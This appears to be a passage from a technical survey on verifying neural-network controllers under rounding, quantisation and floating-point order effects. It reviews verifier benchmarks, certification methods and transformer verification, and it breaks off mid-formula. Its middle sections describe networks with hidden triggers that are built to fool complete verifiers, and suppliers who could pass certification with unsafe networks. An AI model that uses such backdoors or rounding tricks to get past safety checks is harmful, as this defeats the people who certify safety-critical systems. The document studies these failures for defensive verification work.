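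Giacobbe and colleagues measured how often a verdict about the real-number model is wrong for a quantised copy. They trained a handwritten-digit classifier in floating point (784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs) and rounded it to fixed-point formats of 6 to 10 bits. For each of 300 test images, they asked whether changing each pixel by at most one brightness step out of 255 (two steps for the last 100 images) could change the predicted digit. They used Reluplex to check this for the real-number model and Boolector to check it for the exact arithmetic of each quantised network.

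The table leaves out 56 images on which at least one method timed out. Its counts for the other 244 are calculated from the published percentages. A missed attack is an image on which the real-number model is robust but the quantised network is not, and a false alarm is the reverse.

| Bits | Both robust | Missed attacks | False alarms | Both vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 162 | 61 | 8 | 13 |
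| 7 | 207 | 16 | 4 | 17 |
| 8 | 216 | 7 | 1 | 20 |
| 9 | 222 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 222 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

Most of the 61 missed attacks at 6 bits are probably images that the network misreads even when they are unaltered. The 6-bit network misreads 65 of the 244 unaltered images, compared with 13 for the floating-point network, and the counts appear to treat a misread image as vulnerable. Ordinary accuracy tests would reveal these failures, but they would be less likely to reveal the errors at 8 to 10 bits, where the quantised networks are about as accurate as the floating-point network.

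A counterexample for one version of the network may not work on the other, even when both are vulnerable. Of the 20 counterexamples that Reluplex found, 4 did not work on the 10-bit quantised network.

Giacobbe and colleagues also ran a standard gradient-based search for attacks directly on the quantised networks. It missed three attacks at 6 bits, four at 7 and two at 8. At these widths, the search was imperfect but gave far fewer false assurances than complete verification of a network that used different arithmetic.

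The total number of robust images never falls as bits are added. It rises from 170 at 6 bits to 223 at 9 and 10, the same number as for the real-number model. But some individual images are robust at 7 bits and vulnerable at 9 and 10, while others are vulnerable at 7 bits and robust at 8.

Adding fraction bits can change a controller's decision and then change it back. The number 5/16, or 0.3125, rounds to 0.5 with one fraction bit, 0.25 with two and 0.375 with three, if ties round upward. A controller that turns when this value is at least 0.3 would turn with one fraction bit, go straight with two and turn again with three. Giacobbe and colleagues describe a network with four hidden neurons that an attacker can fool with two fraction bits but not with one or three. One fraction bit can store all its weights exactly, so the difference comes only from rounding the sums.

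Verifying a coarse copy of a network and deploying a finer one is unsafe, because some images that are robust at 7 bits are vulnerable at 10. An engineer might do so to save time, since Boolector's median time rose from 18 minutes at 6 bits to almost 9 hours at 10.

A guarantee proved at higher precision can also fail at lower precision. In the network that predicts students' maths marks, changing only a student's gender could change the prediction by up to 15 marks at 10 bits and up to 22 at 6 bits. A 15-mark limit proved for the 10-bit version would therefore not hold for the 6-bit version. The average prediction error did not reveal this problem, as it was 4.59 marks at 10 bits and 4.46 at 6 bits.

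### Rounding in the deployed network

Single precision is much finer than any of these formats, but its rounding errors can still invalidate a proof. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier that translates ReLU networks into mixed-integer programs. They trained one network on digits and one on colour photographs, using a common method for making networks resist attacks, and left the trained weights unmodified.

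They darkened 32 test images from each set until MIPVerify could only just prove that small changes would not alter the network's answer. They then searched for a change within the same limits that did alter it. They repeated the search with five implementations of convolution included with PyTorch. Convolution forms weighted sums of neighbouring pixels, and all five implementations would give identical results in exact arithmetic.

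| Method of computing the convolution | Digits: proofs contradicted, out of 32 | Photographs: proofs contradicted, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

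They contradicted MIPVerify's claim in 82 of 320 cases. Of these, 32 came from the Winograd method, which is faster but has larger rounding errors.

The main cause was rounding in the deployed network. When Jia and Rinard changed a single pixel by less than a millionth, the network's scores jumped irregularly, although no ReLU switched on or off. In exact arithmetic, the scores would have changed smoothly. Rounding in the verifier may have contributed, because its solver also uses floating point.

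CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses bound propagation, did better here, but only because its bounds are too loose to prove a claim that only just holds. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digit images and none of the darkened ones. When Jia and Rinard designed a network themselves, CROWN verified it as robust, but they found counterexamples with all five methods. Verifiers such as CROWN save computation by merging layers whose ReLUs are always on, while the deployed network computes these layers one at a time and rounds in between.

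### Rounding in the solver

A verifier can also give a wrong result when the deployed network computes the right answer. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues gave MIPVerify a digit classifier with a hidden trigger in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021). A small change to an image activates the trigger, which shifts the network's answer to the next digit. The change is at most half the size the robustness property allows, so every test image has a counterexample.

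MIPVerify reported counterexamples for only 4.38% of the images, the same percentage as for the network without the trigger. The network and the verifier both used double precision, but the solver added some numbers in a different order and lost a small term to rounding when adding it to much larger ones. The trigger therefore had no effect in the solver's calculation.

The fault occurred with more than one solver. Zombori and colleagues also tested 8,500 variants of a small single-input network, using MIPVerify with two commercial solvers and one open-source solver. All three solvers declared the property true for every variant, although it was always false.

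They then made preliminary tests of four other verifiers:

- nnenum, which Teuber and colleagues used for their collision-avoidance proofs, wrongly declared the network with the trigger safe on 180 of 980 images and reached no verdict on the rest.
- RefinePoly, which combines bound propagation with a mixed-integer solver, wrongly declared it safe on 33 of 980 images.
- Neurify wrongly declared it safe on all 1,000 images, but this may have been an ordinary programming error, since infinite values appeared among its bounds.
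- ReluVal gave correct answers, but it could only process the small network.

Two standard attack searches found the trigger, one on more than 30% of the images and the other on more than 90%. They exposed a fault that the supposedly complete proof had missed. Neither search found the trigger in a version where it was rarer.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Careful rounding inside the verifier removes this second kind of error, but Szász and colleagues showed in 2025 that a verified guarantee can still fail on the deployment machine. They built networks that behave as expected in exact arithmetic and on some machines but give different answers on others, depending on the order in which the machine adds numbers or the precision it uses. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable, including those that bound their own rounding errors correctly.

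Szász and colleagues distinguish between theoretical and practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, even though the verifier itself calculates in floating point. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce, including when the order of operations varies from run to run. Szász and colleagues prove that the usual ways of achieving theoretical soundness, such as interval arithmetic, do not achieve practical soundness.

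Interval arithmetic rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up after each operation, so the exact result always lies between them. If the deployed network performs the same operations in the same order and precision, its result also lies between them, because rounding to the nearest representable number cannot move a value past bounds that have been rounded outwards.

With a different order, this argument breaks down. Suppose a neuron adds the numbers 2^24, −2^24 and 1 in single precision. The verifier starts with the two large numbers:

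(2^24 − 2^24) + 1 = 1

Both steps are exact, so the lower and upper bounds are both 1, and the verifier is right about the exact sum. The deployed machine starts with the first and last numbers. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24, so it gets

(2^24 + 1) − 2^24 = 0

The output lies outside an interval that contained no error. Zombori and colleagues point out that a proof has to hold for every order of operations that parallel hardware might use. Checking each order separately is infeasible because the 51 terms in an ACAS Xu neuron can be combined in about 3 × 10^78 ways.

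### When ordinary rounding is harmless

Most of these failures involve networks designed to mislead a verifier, or inputs chosen to lie almost exactly on a decision boundary. An engineer who trains a controller honestly may reasonably doubt that they matter, since ordinary rounding errors are tiny. In single precision, one operation changes its result by a factor of at most 1 ± u, where u = 2^−24, or about 0.00000006. *TAO* (2025), a paper on error tolerances for floating-point networks, gives the standard bound for a sum of n terms:

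error ≤ (n − 1)·u / (1 − (n − 1)·u) × (|x1| + … + |xn|)

For an ACAS Xu neuron with 51 terms, the additions cause a rounding error of at most about 0.000003 times the sum of the terms' absolute values, or about 0.0003 if that sum is 100. *TAO* derives the bound for terms added one after another, but it holds for any order, because when n terms are added, none passes through more than n − 1 additions. Later layers can enlarge the error, although individual rounding errors often partly cancel.

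The bound depends on the size of the terms, even when their sum is small. In the example with 2^24, the absolute values of the terms add up to over 33 million, so the bound is about 4, which is larger than the correct answer. Ordinary training rarely produces a network that relies on such extreme cancellation.

The experiments support this view of honestly trained networks. Zombori and colleagues randomly changed every weight in the digit classifier without the trigger by up to one part in a million, about 17 times the largest relative rounding error in single precision. MIPVerify's verdict stayed the same on every test image. In the bit-width measurements, the 10-bit format changed the verdict on only 2 of 244 images, even though its steps of 1/64 are more than 100,000 times the spacing of single-precision numbers just above 1.

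Rounding is therefore unlikely to break a property proved in real arithmetic if the engineer trained the network and the property holds by a wide margin. But the engineer has to know the margin, and a complete verifier that reports only that the property holds does not show it. Property φ3, for example, holds if some other advisory scores even slightly lower than "clear of conflict".

The argument does not protect a buyer who receives a network from someone else. The supplier may have an incentive to pass certification with an unsafe network, and Zombori and colleagues note that the supplier may also control the order of operations in the final product. Jia and Rinard consider two informal safety margins, neither of which solves the problem. One is to verify a network for input changes of up to 0.1 but claim robustness only up to 0.09999, which has no proof behind it. The other is to require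 the winning score to lead by some minimum, which a supplier can defeat by multiplying all the scores by a large number, because this also multiplies the rounding errors.

Decisions near a boundary are a problem even without an adversary. Jia and Rinard prove that any continuous network that is robust for some input, but does not give every input the same answer, has inputs whose robustness holds by an arbitrarily small margin. Their counterexamples use darkened images, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports counterexamples for unaltered test images, within the distance certified for each. A method that certifies the largest distance it can may extend its claim up to the boundary, even for an ordinary image.

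Controllers reach such boundaries in normal operation. ACAS Xu changes its advisory wherever the two lowest scores cross, and an aircraft may pass through such a point during an encounter. Rounding can then determine whether the system advises a left or a right turn. This is harmless if both turns are safe from that position, but if only one is, a closed-loop proof that assumes the advisory computed in real arithmetic may not apply to the flight that follows.

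### What integer addition fixes

Integer addition without overflow is exact, so an ordinary processor, a graphics processor and a verifier all compute the same sum, whatever order they add the numbers in. A network therefore cannot use the order of additions to detect where it is running.

Overflow can make the total depend on the order of the additions again. Hardware that wraps round still gives the same final total in every order, though it may be the wrong total, because each wrap adds or subtracts the same fixed amount. Hardware that clips after every addition can give different totals for different orders. With a limit of 127, (100 + 100) − 100 gives 27, but 100 + (100 − 100) gives 100. Verifying a network on such a device requires knowing the order of the additions or proving that clipping never happens.

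Without overflow, Giacobbe and colleagues' networks lose precision at run time only by rounding each layer's sum. The formula can model this rounding exactly if it uses the device's rounding rule, but the proof may not hold on a device that rounds differently.

Rounding the trained weights to integers before deployment also invalidates an earlier proof, because it creates a different network. The engineer therefore has to do the proof after the conversion and repeat it after every change of bit-width.

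Using integers in the network also doesn't prevent rounding errors in the solver. Mistry and colleagues and Huang and colleagues use Gurobi for integer networks, and it is one of the three solvers that gave false proofs in tests by Zombori and colleagues. Those tests used floating-point networks with extreme values. Small integer weights rule out such values, but Gurobi still uses numerical tolerances.

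## Methods for verifying floating-point networks as they run

Engineers can account for rounding errors in a proof about a floating-point controller in three ways. They can encode every operation bit by bit, prove the property in real arithmetic with a margin larger than any possible rounding error, or convert the network to fixed point and bound how much the conversion changes its outputs.

### What one addition costs in SAT

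Floating-point addition is expensive to encode because the bits that belong together are not lined up at the start. Suppose a format keeps four significant binary digits. To add 13 and 1.375, which it stores as 1.101 × 2^3 and 1.011 × 2^0, a processor takes four steps:

1. Alignment: it shifts the smaller number three places to the right, which gives 0.001011 × 2^3.
2. Addition: 1.101 + 0.001011 = 1.110011.
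3. Normalisation: it shifts the result until the first digit is 1 and adjusts the exponent. This sum needs no shift, but 13 − 12 gives 0.001 × 2^3, which becomes 1.000 × 2^0.
4. Rounding: it keeps four digits, 1.110 × 2^3, so the answer is 14 instead of 14.375.

In an integer network, every shift has a fixed length and needs no clauses. Here the length depends on the exponents, which the solver does not know in advance, so the circuit has to allow for every possible shift. It does this with five rows of switches, which shift the number by 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 places or leave it alone. Each switch passes on one of two bits and takes four clauses. A rough count for single precision, leaving out infinities and other special values, looks like this:

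| Step | Circuit | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare exponents and put the larger number first | 8-bit subtraction and 58 switches | 344 |
| Align | Five rows of 27 switches | 540 |
| Add or subtract | 27 XOR gates and a 27-bit adder | 486 |
| Normalise | Five rows of 27 switches and an 8-bit subtraction | 652 |
| Round | Adding 1 to a 24-bit and an 8-bit number | 224 |
| Total | | 2,246 |

A 24-bit integer addition takes 336 clauses. Multiplying by a known single-precision weight takes about 4,100 more by the same kind of estimate. An ACAS Xu network would therefore need roughly 80 million clauses, about six times as many as its 8-bit version.

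The shifts also make the formula harder to reason about, because the solver cannot determine which bits the adder combines until it has values for both exponents. In a neuron that adds 51 terms, the exponent of each partial sum depends on all the terms before it.

### Software verifiers on network code

Software verifiers, which are general tools for finding bugs in C programs or proving their absence, can build such encodings automatically. They model the program's rounding, overflow and order of operations. A C program fixes the order of operations, which the ONNX format leaves open. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight of these tools on 912 tasks in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*.

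Each task is a self-contained C program. It takes arbitrary inputs, restricts them to a range, runs a network or part of one, and calls an error function if the output violates the property. The verifier has to decide whether any input leads to that call.

Some of the tasks concern SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, a larger x never gives a smaller result. In single precision, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.00000286 gives about 0.93749994. Adding 1 to the second input produces a number halfway between two representable values, which rounds up. The denominator therefore grows proportionally more than the numerator, so the result falls.

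Manino and colleagues knew the right answers in advance for most tasks. They ran single-input functions on every 32-bit number, designed some networks so that the answer follows from their construction, and reran known counterexamples on the C code. But for 125 tasks that they labelled safe, they had to rely on verifiers that assume real arithmetic.

Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task. The table shows the results for the tools' 2024 versions.

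| Tool | Correct "safe" | Correct "unsafe" | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

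On average, the tools gave the right answer on 11% of the tasks and a wrong one on 3%. On the rest they ran out of time or memory, stopped with an error or gave up.

CBMC supplies a counterexample with each "unsafe" verdict, and Manino and colleagues confirmed that some of these verdicts were wrong by running the programs on the counterexamples. Wrong "safe" verdicts are more dangerous because they come with no counterexample to test. Ten of PeSCo's 34 "safe" verdicts were wrong, all ten on ReLU networks that encode SAT formulas.

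Among the tools that gave no wrong verdicts, ESBMC solved the most tasks. The study's five researchers all help to develop it, though they report that they did not change it for the study. Versions from other years did less well on the same tasks. The 2023 version gave 295 wrong verdicts, mostly because of a faulty proof method that an earlier edition of the benchmark first exposed. The 2025 version solved 231 tasks but wrongly declared ten others safe, and the 2026 version gave no wrong verdicts but solved only 114.

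### Mathematical functions and network size

Many activation functions, such as tanh, call C's mathematical library, and 180 of the tasks depend on it. The C99 standard leaves the accuracy of the library's functions to each implementation, so a verifier has to make its own assumptions about them. CBMC often allows a function to return any number, or any number in a plausible range, which explains most of its false alarms.

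Manino and colleagues tried to fix this by adding the source code of two libraries, MUSL and CORE-MATH, to the programs. MUSL cut CBMC's wrong verdicts from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, with little change in the number of correct ones. Other tools did worse with MUSL. PeSCo's wrong verdicts rose from 10 to 45 and CPAChecker's from 0 to 17, and UAutomizer no longer reached a verdict on any task. ESBMC, which already uses parts of MUSL internally, solved 15 fewer tasks and gave three false alarms. A ReLU controller avoids the problem, but many controllers use tanh to keep their commands within limits.

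Size is the greater obstacle. The average tool solved 42% of the tasks on a single layer with 2 to 10 inputs, but less than 10% in every category of whole networks. In the category of small networks with two hidden layers of 4 to 24 neurons each, ESBMC solved 16 of 108 tasks. Ten of the 16 were for networks with four neurons per layer. For wider networks, ESBMC found counterexamples but no proofs.

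The benchmark also contains 296 tasks about controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which balance a pole on a cart, fly an aircraft in formation or dock a spacecraft. The controllers have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. CBMC solved 80 of these tasks, and the other seven tools solved none.

A correct proof of this kind covers only one program with one order of additions. C99 also leaves the accuracy of ordinary addition and multiplication to the implementation, so the engineer must know that the compiler and processor round as the verifier assumes.

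### A bound on the error of a weighted sum

Instead of tracing every rounded bit, one can calculate the largest error that rounding could cause. The bound for sums in the previous section extends to a neuron's weighted sum, in which the multiplications round too. For two products, a processor computes

(w1·x1·(1 + δ1) + w2·x2·(1 + δ2))·(1 + δ3),

where each δ is the relative error of one operation and lies between −u and u. As before, u is 2^−24 in single precision. Each product picks up two error factors, one from its multiplication and one from the addition.

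With n products, each one passes through at most n − 1 additions in any order, so it picks up at most n factors. Together these change it by a proportion of at most (1 + u)^n − 1, which is very close to n·u when n·u is small. Adding up the changes gives

error ≤ ((1 + u)^n − 1) × (|w1·x1| + … + |wn·xn|).

Products too close to zero for the format's normal spacing add a tiny absolute error, and the formula fails if a number overflows.

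In a network shaped like those of ACAS Xu, with six hidden layers and an output layer, each neuron adds a rounding error of at most about 0.0003 if the absolute values of its terms add up to at most 100.

The neuron also receives errors from the layer before. If every incoming value may be wrong by e and the absolute values of the neuron's weights add up to A, these errors contribute at most A·e. The ReLU does not enlarge them. The bound after each layer is therefore

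new e = A·e + 0.0003.

With A = 1.5, the bound grows from 0.0003 after the first layer to about 0.01 at the output. With A = 5, it reaches almost 6. The actual error would usually be far smaller, because the calculation assumes every rounding error has the worst possible size and sign.

The proof in real arithmetic must then allow for this error. If each score can be wrong by up to 0.01, one score can rise by 0.01 while another falls by 0.01, so the winner needs a lead of more than 0.02. For property φ3, which requires some other advisory to have a lower score than "clear of conflict", the engineer would have the solver search for an input on which the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 0.02 above each of the others. If no such input exists, the property also holds for the rounded network. Any real-number verifier can answer this query, although its own rounding errors still need separate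 treatment. With A = 5, the required lead would be about 12, which the network might not have.

### Certification with Lipschitz constants

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) builds this kind of error bound into a fast robustness check. A Lipschitz constant limits how much an output can change per unit of change in the input. If the winning class's output exceeds a rival's by m, and the difference between the two outputs has Lipschitz constant L, no input within distance ε can reverse their order if m > L·ε.

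This argument does not work directly for a floating-point network, which has no Lipschitz constant. Two inputs can be as close as the format allows and still give outputs that differ by a fixed rounding error. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the real-number model and adds two error terms:

m > L·ε + E(centre) + E(ball)

The first error term accounts for the difference between the measured floating-point lead at the original input and the real-number lead there. The Lipschitz constant L limits how much the real-number lead can shrink at any input within distance ε, and the second error term accounts for the difference between real-number and floating-point results at that nearby input. Suppose the measured lead is 0.50, L is 4 and ε is 0.1. The real-number check passes by a margin of 0.50 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.10. The input still passes if the error terms are 0.03 and 0.04, which total 0.07,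 but fails if they are 0.06 and 0.07, which total 0.13.

The error terms come from a layer-by-layer calculation like the one above, but Murray measures a layer's amplification by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input vector. The certifier also checks at each layer that no number can overflow. Murray verified the theory in the Rocq proof assistant, but the certifier is a Python program without such a proof.

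The certifier has a second mode, for use before deployment, that also runs the network in double precision. The difference between the two runs measures the rounding error at that input, to within the much smaller error of double precision. The size of the intermediate values in the double-precision run also tightens the bound for nearby inputs.

Murray tested six networks with five to twelve hidden layers of 128 to 1,024 neurons, and compared the certifier with GPUPoly, a bound-propagation tool that adds a rounding allowance to every product. The table shows verified accuracy in per cent.

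| Data | Lipschitz, real arithmetic | Lipschitz, single precision | Lipschitz, single precision with measurements | GPUPoly, real arithmetic | GPUPoly, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.4 | 95.2 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| Clothing | 79.5 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 49.4 | 17.5 |
| Colour photographs | 36.0 | 17.0 | 27.5 | 41.3 | 3.0 |
| Characters, 62 classes | 75.4 | 74.5 | 75.0 | 74.5 | 52.1 |
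| Characters, 47 classes | 71.3 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 54.5 | 0.7 |
| Particle-physics records | 62.7 | 59.1 | 62.0 | – | – |

The Lipschitz method loses less than four percentage points on five of the six tasks when it accounts for rounding, and measurements recover part of that loss. GPUPoly loses much more because its allowances for rounding compound through the layers. Murray modified it to calculate in double precision and to undercount the single-precision errors. The original single-precision version verified almost nothing except on the digits.

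The comparison is not entirely even. GPUPoly had to prove robustness for a smaller set of changes, which made its task easier. But all the networks were trained in a way that keeps Lipschitz constants small, which favours Murray's method. A controller trained only for a high return might have such a large Lipschitz constant that the check would reject most inputs even without rounding error.

The photographs lose the most because their inputs are large compared with the change the network has to withstand. The network for 62 characters has the same hidden layers and loses about one percentage point. The particle-physics network is more like a controller, taking 28 measurements as inputs and giving one of two answers. In narrower versions with 128 neurons per layer, accounting for rounding reduced the share of certified inputs by only 0.4 points.

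Murray also tested networks whose rounding errors had been deliberately enlarged. These networks kept nearly all of their accuracy and still passed the real-number check on most images. The new certifier rejected every input to them, which was correct for the inputs whose certificates were known to be false. It also certifies nothing in 16-bit floating point, where the unit roundoff u is 8,192 times as large as in single precision.

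Each network needs seconds to minutes of preparation, after which a check takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop. That could be fast enough to check a controller's choice between advisories at every step. But each certificate covers only the neighbourhood of one input, not the range of situations covered by a property like φ3.

The error bound holds for every order of addition, so the engineer does not need to know how the hardware groups the terms. But the theory assumes that every operation rounds to the nearest value, and it does not cover methods such as Winograd convolution, which compute different products. Murray found that TensorFlow replaces extremely small single-precision results with zero. Slightly larger constants account for this, but Murray has not yet checked that extension in Rocq.

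### Mixed-integer programs and unknown orders

A mixed-integer program can also include rounding. Murray describes FMIPVerify, a tool from *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Shifu Yang and colleagues, 2024), which represents floating-point results by intervals of real numbers. For a non-negative exact sum s and its rounded value z, for example, a constraint of this kind could be

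(1 − u)·s ≤ z ≤ (1 + u)·s.

The program can then handle many inputs and neurons together, whereas simple bound propagation treats each neuron separately. This makes the problem much harder to solve. The tests used 7 × 7 pixel images and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's. The solver's tolerance also has to be smaller than the rounding error it models, which is about 0.00000006 for values near 1.

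An interval bound covers only one order of addition unless the tool is designed to cover others. Szász and colleagues, who showed how networks can exploit this, argue that sound verification is significantly harder computationally for the deployed network than for the real-number model. Their group at the University of Szeged has since worked with the car-parts company Continental to develop an algorithm for the problem. Slides from Continental (2026) name two verifiers that use it, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, and list their publication as forthcoming.

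The slides give a verifier's intervals for the sum of 2^53, 1 and 1 in double precision, the earlier example of a result that depends on the order:

| Order | Computed result | Interval from the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | Only 2^53 + 2 |

The second interval misses the first result. The error bound for sums gives a range that covers both results, because with three terms and two additions it allows an error of about 2 around the exact sum of 2^53 + 2. Such ranges are difficult to keep narrow through many layers.

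Rounding in the verifier's own calculations is a separate problem. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot address it with interval arithmetic on graphics processors. Their method makes the proof reliable for the real-number model, but an engineer still has to allow for rounding in the deployed network.

### Deploying in fixed point instead

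An engineer can avoid most of these difficulties by deploying the controller in fixed point. The integer encodings described earlier can verify the converted network directly, but they scale poorly. Alternatively, the engineer can prove the property for the real-number model and then bound the difference between that model and the fixed-point network. As before, if conversion changes no score by more than E, a score that leads by more than 2E will still be the highest afterwards.

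A fixed-point neuron adds its products exactly and rounds only once, by at most half a step, so the bound on the difference can be small. With 12 fraction bits, half a step is about 0.00012, less than half the 0.0003 in the floating-point example. With A = 1.5 and seven layers, the total error is at most 0.004, compared with 0.01 for single precision. The fixed-point format needs about 20 bits to hold numbers up to 100.

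This calculation assumes that the weights and inputs fit the format exactly, which trained weights rarely do. If an input of 60 is multiplied by a weight that is wrong by 0.0001, the product is wrong by 0.006, and 50 such errors can add up to 0.3. One remedy is to round the weights first and then prove the property for the real-number network with the rounded weights. The proof then only has to allow for rounding during the calculation.

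If the original network has already been formally verified or extensively tested, the engineer may prefer to compare the converted network with it. QEBVerif, which Zhang, Song and Sun published in 2023, makes this comparison. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) describes it as the state of the art. QEBVerif first uses a fast interval analysis to bound the difference between the two networks' outputs, then tightens the bounds with a mixed-integer program if necessary. A slower variant of the first stage also tracks linear relationships between values.

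Debbas and colleagues use zonotopes, which also track such relationships. A zonotope represents each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. For example, a number between 0 and 1 becomes 0.5 + 0.5ε. In the earlier example of two neurons that always carry this same number, subtracting one from the other cancels ε and gives exactly 0.

Rounding is not linear, so the analysis encloses the rounded value in a strip between x − 0.5 and x + 0.5, where x is the neuron's value in steps. If x lies between 0.2 and 2.3, the strip alone would allow results from −0.3 to 2.8. A constrained zonotope also limits the result to between 0 and 2, the smallest and largest values that rounding can produce here. Debbas and colleagues treat rounding and clipping as a single operation, which adds one new unknown per neuron instead of two.

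They send one zonotope through the real-number network and another through the quantised one, and subtract the outputs. On ACAS Xu networks, they compared the results with QEBVerif's slower variant:

- For the two smallest input ranges, constrained zonotopes gave error bounds that were 70% to 85% narrower on average and took 65% to 80% less time. The gains varied with the number of bits.
- For larger input ranges, QEBVerif's bounds were tighter.
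- Plain zonotopes, without the extra conditions, were almost 300 times faster on average and gave looser bounds.

A controller property usually covers a wide range of inputs, where constrained zonotopes lose their advantage in precision. An engineer could split the range into small pieces and analyse each one, but the number of pieces grows quickly with the number of input variables.

A bound on the difference is also useful in a closed loop. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* models finite precision as a game in which the opponent may disturb the network's command within a set limit. If the fixed-point command never differs from the original by more than that limit, the safety proof also applies to the fixed-point network.

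When the bound is too large to guarantee agreement everywhere, the controller can check as it runs whether the two versions might disagree. Suppose their scores never differ by more than 0.05. If the quantised network's best score exceeds its second-best by more than 0.1, the original would make the same choice. Otherwise, the controller can run the original network or fall back on a safe action. CoMPAQt, from *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025), also detects inputs on which the two versions may disagree. Murray notes, however, that such comparisons assume real arithmetic for both networks. Debbas and colleagues likewise treat the original as a real-number network.

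This assumption matters little if only the fixed-point network is on board and the proof concerns the real-number model, but it matters more if the fallback is a floating-point network, because that network's rounding errors also need a bound.

### Proofs, sizes and hardware

| Method | What it proves | Sizes reached | What the engineer must know about the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-exact verification of C code | The property holds for one program, including rounding and overflow | ESBMC's proofs for one family of small networks stop at four neurons per layer; CBMC solved 80 of 296 controller tasks with up to 256 neurons per layer | Order of operations, rounding rule, compiler behaviour and mathematical library |
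| Real-number proof with a rounding-error bound | The property holds for every order of addition, if the margin is large enough | Murray: up to twelve hidden layers, or five layers of 1,024 neurons, for small changes around single inputs | Number format, rounding rule, treatment of very small numbers, and that the device computes ordinary weighted sums |
| Fixed-point deployment with a bound on the difference | The deployed outputs stay within a stated distance of the real-number model | Debbas and colleagues: ACAS Xu networks with 300 hidden neurons, with the tightest bounds for small input ranges | Bit-widths, rounding rule and clipping limits; the order of addition does not matter without overflow |

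## Whether the methods reach large learned policies

The controllers in the preceding proofs have at most about a thousand neurons and a dozen or so inputs. Many newer robots instead use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, consider it infeasible to verify such large robot policies as a whole with current tools. Another kind of large learned policy is the language-model agent, which reads and writes text, some of which a program carries out as commands, such as deleting a file.

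Most of these policies are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are fragments of words or patches of an image, and represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. Each layer passes information between the vectors.

### Parameters and inputs

The largest network in the 2026 verification competition, an image classifier, has 138 million parameters. A language model with 2 billion parameters is small by current standards. Language models also run once for every token they write, and each token becomes part of the next input. A claim about a 1,000-token answer therefore covers 1,000 linked runs, much like an unrolled control loop.

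The number of inputs is a separate problem. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, while an ACAS Xu network takes five. Verifiers often split a wide input range into pieces, but halving the range of every number in the image once would give 2^150,528 pieces. Proofs about images therefore usually cover small changes to a single image, and a moving robot will rarely see anything that close to an image someone has checked. Text has fewer inputs, but each can take many values. A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 10^51 prompts of ten tokens.

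### Attention, softmax and normalisation

Transformers also use operations that are hard to encode. Attention scores each pair of tokens by taking the dot product of one token's query vector and the other's key vector. Both vectors depend on the input, so the encoding cannot simplify the multiplications as it can when one factor is a known weight. With 100 tokens and vectors of 512 numbers, one layer needs about 5 million of these multiplications.

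The softmax function then turns the scores x1 to xn into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight i = e^(xi) / (e^(x1) + … + e^(xn))

Softmax turns scores of 2 and 0, for example, into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, using exponentials that a computer can only approximate. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, note that a program may also shift all the scores by a constant to avoid overflow. This makes no difference in exact arithmetic but affects the rounding, and the shift is visible only in the source code.

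Normalisation in a transformer usually divides each vector by a measure of its size, which involves a square root. Binarised networks avoid the square root because the encoder merges their normalisation constants into a threshold. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) uses a similar rewriting for networks that process graphs, because the software verifier ESBMC does not directly support square roots. The rewriting doesn't work when the square root depends on the current input, as it usually does in a transformer.

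Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use bound propagation instead of an exact encoding. Suppose a query number q and a key number k both lie between 0 and 1. Their product is at most q and also at most k. The smaller of the two is the better limit, but it is not a linear function, and bound propagation needs linear limits. Liu and colleagues therefore use

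(1 − α)·q + α·k,

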